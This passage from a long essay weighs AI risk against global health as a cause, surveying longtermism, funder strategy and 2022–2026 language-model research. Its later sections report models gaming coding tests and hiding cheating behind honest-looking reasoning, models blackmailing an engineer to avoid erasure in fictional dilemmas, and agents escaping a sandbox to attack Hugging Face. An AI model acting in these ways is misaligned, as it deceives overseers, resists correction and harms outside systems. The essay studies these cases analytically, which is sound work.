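| Lives saved by solving 1% of the problem | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| % of the problem solved by 1% more money | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Current spending | $1 billion | $5 billion |
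| Cost of 1% more money | $10 million | $50 million |
| Cost per life saved | $1,250 | $2,500 |

An extra $10 million for AI saves 800,000 × 0.01 = 8,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each. An extra $50 million for the disease saves 100,000 × 0.2 = 20,000 lives, at $2,500 each. The AI spending saves lives at half the cost, even though it solves a much smaller share of the problem.

If safety research works only a tenth as well as assumed in the table, the cost per life rises to $12,500, and fighting the disease becomes the better cause by a factor of five. An error of that size would be easy to make, because nobody can count the extinctions that a research grant has prevented the way researchers can count the children who die with and without a vaccine.

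The ranking does hold if future people are counted. If extinction would mean the loss of 8 trillion present and future lives, a thousand times the earlier figure, the cost per life falls to $1.25, and a tenfold cut in tractability raises it only to $12.50. A donor who counts future people can therefore be very unsure how well safety research works and still rank it first.

According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours' 2016 scores made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries. That figure is the product of three ratios, so overrating AI risk tenfold on each would account for a factor of a thousand.

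### Strong longtermism and Ord's estimate

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2019), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended a stronger version, arguing that in a wide class of decisions the best option is the one with the best expected effects on the very long run. In the 2021 version, they point out that we may be living early in history. Recorded history covers 5,000 years, but humanity has over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and Earth could remain habitable for a billion years.

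Thornley, in his *Summary* of the paper, separates a claim about value, that effects on the far future matter most to how good our actions are, from a claim about duty, that those effects matter most to what we should do. A person can accept the first and reject the second. For example, a parent might agree that a stranger needs their savings more than their child does, but still keep the money for the child.

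Greaves and MacAskill also made assumptions about AI that they considered cautious, namely that the chance of an AI catastrophe within a century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would then lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. On their lowest estimate of the future population, 10^14 people, that is equivalent to saving a billion lives, or one per dollar. The charities that GiveWell recommends spend several thousand dollars for each life they save.

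In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave much higher odds. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. He meant these personal judgements only as a guide to the rough size of each risk.

Ord started from expert opinion at the time, which gave roughly even odds that AI would outperform people at almost every task within a century. His 1 in 10 estimate therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. By late 2026, many forecasters expected such AI within years. Someone who accepts that 1 in 5 chance but now thinks such AI is almost certain to arrive this century would put the overall risk closer to 1 in 5 than 1 in 10.

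### Objections and replies

Thorstad, who also criticised the power-seeking theorems, has argued that Bostrom's sum leaves out later dangers. People who survive this century still have to survive the next one. If the risk of extinction in every later century is *r*, humanity can expect to last 1/r centuries once it gets through the present one, counting the present one. A project that cuts this century's risk by *d* then gains on average

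d × 1/r centuries

If *d* is one percentage point and *r* is 1%, the gain is 0.01 × 100 = 1 century, far less than Bostrom's 10 million years. The formula gives Bostrom's figure only if the risk in each later century is 1 in 10 million. In Thorstad's model, the more dangerous someone believes the coming centuries to be, the less they should expect to gain by preventing extinction in this one.

The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils". Ord holds that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself before becoming wise enough to avoid doing so, and that the danger will fall if we get through this period. Thorstad accepts that such a fall would restore most of the value of preventing extinction, but he doubts that we have good reason to expect the risk to fall so steeply and for so long. Whether we do depends partly on one's model of AI. If a superintelligence with the right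 goals could guard against every later threat, risk might fall steeply once it exists. People who think of AI as an ordinary technology have less reason to expect that, so they may consider extinction less valuable to prevent as well as less likely.

Even under Thorstad's formula, the case for some safety work is strong. One extra century of life for billions of people is an enormous benefit by any charity's standards, but it isn't large enough to outweigh everything else regardless of what the work costs or how likely it is to succeed.

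Another objection is that maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism when the stakes are large enough. A 1 in a trillion chance of securing Bostrom's 10^23 lives is worth 10^11 lives on average, so someone maximizing expected value would choose that gamble over saving a billion people for certain. Karnofsky had rejected this kind of reasoning in 2012.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the chances are not so tiny when society considers its spending as a whole. By their figures, $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a $100 donation cuts it by 1 in a trillion, so their reply works only if donors judge their gifts together, as voters often do with their votes.

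Ignoring small probabilities altogether would also be risky. Suppose a government dismisses every danger with less than a 1 in a million chance of happening. If it faces a million independent dangers, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million, it will ignore them all, even though there is a 39% chance that at least one will happen. A defensible rule would have to discount remote chances without ignoring their combined probability, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

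People are also uncertain whether a given action will make the far future better or worse. For example, Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who provide most of Open Philanthropy's money, gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million in 2017 as part of an effort to reduce AI risk. The grant may have made a leading company more careful or helped start a race. Nine years later, it is still hard to tell which effect was larger.

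Longtermists answer that this uncertainty affects every cause, since saving a child's life also changes who will be born in later centuries in ways no one can predict. They add that extinction is unusual because it is permanent, so preventing it this decade has an effect that does not fade. This argument gives a good reason to care about extinction, but it does not show which grants would prevent it. A donor who demands evidence that a programme works will still find more for bed nets than for AI safety.

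Finally, many people believe that they owe more to a child with malaria than to someone who might exist in a million years. On some views, failing to bring a happy person into existence wrongs nobody. Greaves and MacAskill accept that people may have special duties and some freedom to favour those close to them, but argue that these considerations give way when enough is at stake in the far future and helping it violates no one's rights. This reply depends on the stakes being enormous, so anyone persuaded by Thorstad can reasonably reject it.

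### Two routes to prioritising AI

A person can reject longtermism and still give AI risk top priority, because the argument can rest on a high risk to people alive now instead of on the number of people who could live in the future.

*$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) cites a World Health Organization estimate that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024. At that rate, malaria would kill 61 million people in a century. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion, so a chance of about 0.8% this century would mean as many expected deaths as malaria, even without counting future generations. A 10% chance would mean about 13 times as many. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 can't be converted directly into deaths, because it includes catastrophes that people would survive, such as permanent loss of control.

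This comparison covers only importance. The donor still has to estimate how much of each problem the next dollar would solve, and in the invented example a tenfold cut in tractability reversed the ranking. The second route is therefore more vulnerable to doubts about safety research, but it avoids most of the objections to longtermism because it doesn't depend on Thorstad's later centuries or on the moral status of people who may never exist.

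The two routes also lead to different priorities. If a disaster killed 99% of humanity and the survivors rebuilt, someone who cares only about people alive now would consider it almost as bad as extinction. A longtermist would consider it far less bad, because nearly all of the future would remain. A longtermist would therefore give more weight to refuges that let a small group survive, while someone who follows the second route would put more into preventing the disaster.

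They can disagree about speed as well. Bostrom considered people who think our duties are mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway. He wrote that if nobody alive now will benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them on average. He thought this loss was comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, and expected the best cause to depend on where a particular donor could contribute most. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people alive in 2003 would survive to have vastly longer and better lives. Those people would lose a great deal by dying before the technology arrived, so their interests favour speed as well as safety. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper. Carl Shulman and Thornley followed the second route using government cost-benefit methods, and the economist Charles Jones weighed the risk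 against growth.

Forecasts that superhuman AI will arrive sooner have made the second route more important. If it is three years away, nearly all of its possible victims are already alive, whereas most would not yet be born if it were a century away.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI risk as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it continued to advise people on other problems too. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus its proactive effort on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, and that there was still time to influence the outcome before laws and norms became fixed.

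80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains what this meant in practice. The organisation would keep existing articles on subjects unrelated to AGI online, though it might promote them less, and would publish almost nothing new on those subjects. Its job board would still list other jobs, but with a higher bar for inclusion. Biosecurity remained in scope where AI made it more dangerous. The organisation said that its values had not changed and that not everyone who wanted to do good should work on AI. It accepted that other causes would become more neglected as a result and hoped new groups would take them up.

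In January 2026 it changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above 50%. The revision slightly weakened the case for urgency but did not change the strategy.

Some members of the movement objected to how 80,000 Hours had decided to shift to AI. *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, by a newcomer to effective altruism, said the shift might be justified but criticised the lack of openness and consultation. Many people had first encountered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours' advice on a wide range of causes. Another critic suggested a separate brand for AI careers, so that the original would keep its reputation as a neutral adviser if progress in AI slowed.

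A commenter called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to conditions under which it would return to its broader work, such as investment in AI falling below a stated sum or models failing a stated benchmark by 2030. The organisation had said it would look for signs that its strategy was going wrong, but it had not named any. The request was sensible, because an organisation that hires for one cause and builds its audience around it will find it hard to judge later whether that cause still deserves priority.

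A wider criticism was that people working on AI safety might come to treat it as an end in itself. Arden Koehler, replying to a critic who saw 80,000 Hours as part of this trend, agreed that there were some worrying signs, but said she had also met people in AI safety who questioned whether the field's prevailing views were best for the world. She wanted more research comparing causes. 80,000 Hours' strategy allows for little of this research, because the organization plans to do hardly any research on careers in other areas.

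### Where Coefficient Giving's money goes

Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), had spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing, and had doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that people who expected AGI soon had made much better predictions than he had. AI risk also seemed to have become more tractable. In early 2025 the organisation's technical team found that more capable models made safety experiments easier, and that the field was now shorter of money and people than of useful ideas.

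According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year, including $352 million committed in August. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by September 2026.

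Spending on present suffering grew as well. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts that year's grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million. In July 2026 the organisation raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. By 30 November it had funded 30 of the recommended grants, worth about $373 million. It also promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028. Reid says $2 billion of this is for malaria.

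A funder that strictly followed Bostrom's 2003 conclusion would spend nothing on malaria unless doing so also reduced existential risk. Coefficient Giving instead divides its money among several moral outlooks, so it does not rely completely on one estimate of the future population. Within an outlook, and sometimes between them, it tries to allocate money so that the last dollar given to each cause does equal good. Its budget is therefore weak evidence of which cause its staff think is best.

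Coefficient Giving increased its health spending partly because of its expectations about AI. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives as the main reason that the organisation expected other donors to arrive, which would make the cheapest ways to save lives harder to find. A secondary reason was that safe transformative AI could make the world so much richer that it would need less aid later, so money set aside for health would do more good if spent now.

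Claims that AI is taking money from global health are hard to check. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, added up the movement's grants and at first concluded that AI and other longtermist causes were squeezing health funding. After commenters pointed out missing grants, Jacco added more data and withdrew some of the conclusions. Coefficient Giving's figures for 2026 show both kinds of spending rising, but not how much health would have received without the interest in AI.

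Much of the expected new money would come from the AI industry. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would come to about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. Such donations would give charities that work on AI risk a financial interest in the success of the companies they worry about. Coefficient Giving has dealt with part of this problem in its own investments. It said in October 2026 that any shares it received from investments in AI and biosecurity companies would normally go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation.

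The growth in spending has also made AI safety less neglected, which changes the calculation that justified the spending. Suppose spending on AI in the invented example rises from $1 billion to $6 billion and nothing else changes. A 1% increase then costs $60 million, the cost per life rises from $1,250 to $7,500, and the next dollar does more good against the disease. Health funders face falling returns too. GiveWell now accepts programmes 6 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, where it previously required 8 times, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

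## 2022 to 2026: What language models have shown about each model

When Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours first gave priority to AI, they relied on descriptions of machines that nobody had built. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have been able to test parts of those descriptions on systems that millions of people use. The older models of AI implied different things about such systems:

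- Ideal agents (Hutter, Omohundro, Bostrom): more capable systems have more consistent preferences and pursue them more steadily, and they seize their reward once they can.
- Tools and services (Karnofsky, Drexler): systems report to people or do limited tasks, and the main danger is what their owners do with them.
- Accident-prone trained systems (Amodei and colleagues): systems satisfy the letter of a badly written reward.
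- Learned inner goals (Hubinger and colleagues): training leaves a network with a goal that nobody chose, and the network may hide it.
- Simulators (Janus): behaviour depends on which character the text calls up.

The tests are relevant to the early steps of Bostrom's argument, such as what goals a machine acquires. They don't settle the later steps, because no experiment can yet show what a machine would do if it were able to overpower everyone.

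### Goals learned from human writing

In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) argue that language models should acquire roughly human goals because they gain their abilities by imitating human writing, and that in conversation they mostly behave as if they have. Arguments that AI could cause human extinction often treat a machine's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. Salib and Goldstein think this describes language models poorly, and find it hard to imagine one fetching paperclips for a user and then recounting them until it had consumed the world.

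This undermines forecasts that depend on a random draw, but it does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, also rates most current language models as pretty well aligned.

Salib has separately questioned Omohundro's claim that AI systems will tend to improve themselves. An AI system that builds a smarter successor cannot be sure the successor will share its goals, the same problem people face when they build AI, so a rational system might decline to build one. This is a fair point about a system that decides for itself, but such reluctance offers little protection when a company orders its systems to help build the next ones.

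Salib and Goldstein warn that reinforcement learning may undo some of the reassurance. Developers of reasoning models start with an ordinary language model and then reward long chains of reasoning that reach the right answer in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. DeepMind trained AlphaZero in a similar way, and people sometimes find such programs' strategies incomprehensible. A purchasing network trained only on managers' emails will haggle like a manager, but one also trained on a million simulated orders, with a reward for low prices, might learn that placing and cancelling large orders panics suppliers into cutting their quotes.

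Human-like goals would not guarantee safety either. People compete for scarce resources, and the results range from petty crime to world war. Salib and Goldstein expect people and AI systems to compete too, so they propose letting sufficiently capable systems make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, as a first step towards peaceful cooperation. The proposal makes most sense if AI systems have fairly stable interests, because it would be hard to make contracts with a system whose interests changed from day to day.

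### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented the events in pairs, asked which the system would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put the pairs in both orders, recorded how often each event won, and then searched for utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their formula each event *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

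P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which here turns the gap between two averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, each event wins half the time. If the gap equals the square root in the formula, the event with the higher average wins 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger language models better. For the largest, less than 1% of the sampled triples showed circular preferences like those of Omohundro's traveller, compared with the quarter expected if choices were made by tossing a coin. Larger language models also valued a gamble at closer to the average utility of its outcomes, which is how an expected-utility maximiser would value it.

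Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether language systems value some situations as means to an end. They used 20 small scenarios in which one situation led to a good result more often than another, for instance 70% of the time against 20%. The larger systems rated the situations much as if they valued them for their likely results. The effect disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

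Some of the preferences were objectionable. By the researchers' calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as highly as about ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences. But they tended to rate outcomes poorly if an AI gained power by force.

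All of these were answers to a questionnaire, and nothing depended on them. The ten-to-one figure comes from curves that the researchers fitted to choices about various numbers of people, so it does not mean that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans in a real emergency. Mazeika and colleagues say that their results don't show present systems resisting changes to their values. The forced-choice method would also record a habit as indifference, because a language model that always answered "A" would pick each event half the time once the researchers swapped the order.

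Consistency might also come directly from the training text. Most writers would rather receive a parrot than a broken leg, and a good predictor of human writing will reproduce that ranking whether or not it has preferences of its own. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of different companies' systems grow more alike as the systems improve, and they suspect that shared training data is the reason. Still, they could estimate a language model's utilities from its internal activity with a simple linear formula, and more accurately in larger systems, so the rankings are not just a product of how the researchers worded the questions.

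The evidence that the rankings guide behaviour is weaker. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest systems named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, whereas AIXI would do so every time. Even a perfect score on this test would not by itself establish that a system has a dangerous goal, because Shah's robot, which twitches forever, is also perfectly coherent.

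### Whether mistakes are systematic or random

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, while a confused one should fail in many. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to ask which kind of failure grows as AI improves. They split a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a purchasing system handles the same order 30 times. If it picks the same wrong supplier every time, the error is all bias. If its choices vary, much of the error is variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0 for consistent mistakes to 1 for entirely inconsistent ones.

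Hägele and colleagues usually ran each question at least 30 times on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much more incoherent, though about as accurate.

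Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it steadily.

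Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. This is evidence against the ideal-agent model, in which more capable AI pursues a goal more consistently, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if bias² drops from 6 to 0.5 and variance from 4 to 1.5, incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, even though total error falls from 10 to 2.

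The measure can also classify deliberate harm as randomness. A system might blackmail an engineer in 20 runs out of 100 and behave properly in the rest. If we score blackmail as 1 and good behaviour as 0, the average is 0.2, so bias² is 0.04, the variance is 0.16 and incoherence is 80%. Yet the system may have followed a coherent plan in each of the 20 runs.

Hägele and colleagues point out a third limit. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives for those tasks were not meaningfully wrong. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors shrink. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

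Randomness is easy to reduce in some settings. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over a group of attempts, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group. A company could use this method to choose a supplier, but not to email a customer, because it can send only one version of the email.

### Cheating that spreads

The cleaning robot that covers up a mess to collect its reward was a hypothetical example in 2016. Language models now do the equivalent in programming by passing the tests without solving the problem. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that after language models learned such hacks in the company's training environments, they also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming.

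Outsiders had no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's training methods, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute with openly available models. They trained four language models, with 7 billion to 120 billion weights, on contest programming problems that contained three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the researchers described the loopholes in the instructions and told the models not to use them. In the other, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers describing the hacks, then gave them the problems without mentioning the loopholes.

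All four language models learned to cheat in most of the runs in which they were told not to. In the version with invented documents, only the two models from the Olmo family did.

Misbehaviour beyond cheating varied between tests and between copies of the same model. After learning to cheat, one copy of the smallest Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, while a second copy, trained the same way from a different random start, did so in 39%. Across six tests of misbehaviour, the two copies averaged only 12.8% and 10%, and the framing test accounted for most of each average. Among the highest-scoring systems that had read about the loopholes in their instructions, averages ranged from 4% to 6.4%. When the researchers combined the two methods, misbehaviour in the largest system fell.

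In two of the four systems, the invented documents raised misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found. Part of the effect may therefore come from text about cheats rather than from rewards for cheating. The result would then concern how models respond to characters in text as much as how they respond to reward.

Together, the two studies support the claim that reward hacking can spread to other misbehaviour, but they don't reliably show how often it will. Golechha and colleagues also found that some systems wrote out an apparently honest attempt at the problem and then cheated, so a supervisor who read only the written reasoning would have missed the cheating. This happened more often when the training strongly penalised a system for drifting from its original behaviour.

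### How far good behaviour spreads

If bad habits can carry over to new situations, good ones might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, starting from an earlier result. Anthropic had placed language models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads in a company's emails that an engineer is about to erase it and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, threatened to reveal the affair.

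Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs across three such tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues then trained it further on various sets of examples, which they measured in tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes).

| Further training | Size of training set | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
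| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to do harm in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations advising people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, the AI faces no temptation and takes no action, yet training on them worked as well as training on a set 28 times as large that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate went back up to 19%.

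Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original blackmail to Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat. When the system was given email and other tools, they think, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories do. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Later reinforcement learning did not undo such gains. All of this fits the simulator model well.

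Training a model directly on dilemmas like those in the test can improve its score without fixing the underlying fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about their intended character before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents came first. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that no set of labelled smiles could settle which rule the teacher meant. Li and colleagues used the documents to push a network towards one rule without changing the examples. This is roughly the built-in leaning that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assumed an advanced agent would lack.

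Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher gave a gloomier account. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and computer systems and had tried to cover up prohibited actions.

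The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to some very different situations, but they did not claim that it would stop a system from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating. Lindsey was describing a wider range of behaviour in more capable systems, so his account deserves more weight as a guide to how well alignment training works at the end of 2026. He also warned that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so researchers who rely on reading that reasoning will catch less.

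### The case for AIXI in 2026

AIXI consists of a predictor, which weighs every program that fits the evidence, and a planner, which picks the action with the highest expected reward. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, a 2026 essay on an online forum for AI researchers, argues that modern systems have come to resemble this design. A network trained on text is close to a black-box predictor, because it gives probabilities for what comes next but most of its workings are unreadable. Reinforcement learning then adds the reward. The essay concedes that the match is imperfect, because reinforcement learning shapes a network's behaviour without producing a separate planner that anyone could inspect.

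Alex Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems, had already disputed the second half of the comparison with the slogan "reward is not the optimization target". On his view, reward shapes a network during training, but the network need not aim for reward. For example, the purchasing program receives a point for every dollar it saves, and each point strengthens the connections that were active when it haggled well. After thousands of orders, it may be strongly disposed to haggle but contain nothing that represents points. AIXI, in contrast, calculates its expected points before every action.

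A commenter on the essay raised a related objection, that AIXI's definition already includes its goal, which is to maximise reward. The definition therefore cannot explain how a trained network comes to have one goal and not another, which is the main thing to explain for anyone who worries about learned inner goals.

A long reply in the same discussion takes up both objections. It grants that today's systems do not collect reward over a lifetime as AIXI does, but expects companies to run them on tasks lasting weeks and to update their weights along the way. A competent system could then tell how well it was scoring, and developers might simply tell it. The reply goes on to list three ways in which such a system could still end up pursuing something other than reward:

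- The rewards stop or change when the company puts the system to work, and its old aim no longer makes sense.
- The system becomes intelligent enough to reflect on itself, stops caring about reward, and behaves well only until it has a chance to act.
- The system never aimed at reward. It aimed at something that went along with reward until the world changed.

The reply's writer had become less worried about the last two, especially the one about a system that never aimed at reward. The writer argued that a network has to generalise well to be dangerous, and that one which generalises well across thousands of tasks should have learned to pursue the reward those tasks had in common. A change of circumstances that could break its goal should also break its abilities.

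That last step is doubtful. The discount-seeking network from the earlier discussion of inner goals bought 200 tonnes of steel when the factory needed 100, yet it haggled as skilfully as ever. A system can fully achieve a mistaken goal without the kind of failure, such as a deal falling through, that would expose a mistaken belief about prices.

AIXI's defenders have a better answer to the charge that it cannot represent this kind of failure at all. AIXI has to learn where its rewards come from, and with an unlucky prior it may keep a false belief about their source forever. From the outside, it would look much like a system with a wrong goal. Another commenter suggested treating AIXI as a baseline and asking when, and how closely, trained agents come to resemble it. This seems the most useful role for the equation now, because people can measure that resemblance instead of arguing about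 definitions.

### How the warnings changed

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They warn that a system rewarded for one thing in training ultimately pursues another, which nobody chose, so even a developer who wrote a perfect reward would be in danger. This continues Yudkowsky's side of his 2006 argument with Hibbard.

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the lecture and a summary of its argument. He argued that current training produces systems that pursue high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, he said, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

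His main example was an accident at OpenAI. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* reports that in July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, the company's agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They divided the work among themselves. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano said the agents had been cheating to get a good mark.

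According to the summary of the lecture, this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. These are large differences. Fourie discusses security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, but does not count them as direct evidence of instrumental goals. The events at OpenAI do show that agents can cooperate on a large scale against their developers' restrictions, even when they are only pursuing a test score.

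Christiano gave no calculation for his warning and said any figure would be a subjective opinion. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he hoped the real chance was much lower. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He helped invent the training from human feedback that made chatbots practical. He now expects that method to break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

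In 2019 he described companies and governments that chase measurable targets until people lose the ability to steer. By 2026 he was describing the same fault inside the training process, which brought his warning much closer to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about AIXI.

His account has different practical implications from Yudkowsky and Soares's. If a system seeks high scores, developers can improve the grading, look for cheating and avoid training on tasks that reward it. They should also see many minor cases of cheating before any serious ones, because a score-seeker cheats whenever it expects to get away with it. If the system instead has a hidden goal, better grading may only teach it to wait, and researchers need to examine its internals.

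The experiments so far give more support to Christiano's view, since they include many cases of networks cheating for a reward and none in which ordinary training produced a network with a secret, lasting plan. But cheating is easier to detect because it leaves traces in the test results, while a network that successfully hid its goal would look well-behaved.

### Which parts of each model have held

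Amodei and colleagues' account of accident-prone systems has the best predictive record. They predicted that systems would exploit badly written rewards (reward hacking) and fail in unfamiliar conditions, and both now happen in commercial products. But they treated reward hacking as a problem within a particular task and did not foresee that it might make a system behave badly on other tasks.

The simulator model explains results that the other models do not, such as the effect of changing an AI's name or training it on stories about decent machines. It is less useful for explaining the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whose behaviour is easier to understand as the pursuit of a score.

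Two parts of the ideal-agent model have held up. Stated preferences become more consistent as systems grow, and systems pursue the reward instead of the purpose behind it. But language models' goals don't look like random draws, and their behaviour becomes less consistent over long tasks. How far that remains true may depend on how much of their ability comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning.

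Karnofsky's tool model describes early chatbots fairly well, but Gwern was right that companies would turn such tools into agents. Drexler's services model has held up better on economics than on safety. Companies do run many copies of a system on separate tasks, as he expected. But his safeguards need checkers that fail independently, and Mazeika and colleagues found that different companies' systems grow more alike in their preferences. Hägele and colleagues cite research in which the systems' errors grow more alike too, so checkers from different companies may miss the same bad orders. The agents at OpenAI worked together, which goes beyond making similar errors.

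Hubinger and colleagues' theory of learned inner goals remains the least settled. Sonnet 4.5 supports its starting point, that a network can behave perfectly on examples like those in its training and still not have learned what its developers meant. The main danger in the theory is a network that understands its training and behaves well to protect a goal of its own. The experiments give no estimate of how often training produces such a network.

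## 2023 to 2025: Whether concern about extinction draws attention from present harms

Experiments on language models provide evidence about what AI might do, but not about which harms a government or donor should deal with first. Since 2023, critics have argued that public talk of extinction distorts this choice by drawing attention away from people whom AI already harms. The complaint is older than ChatGPT. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a Microsoft researcher, calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

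### The letters of 2023

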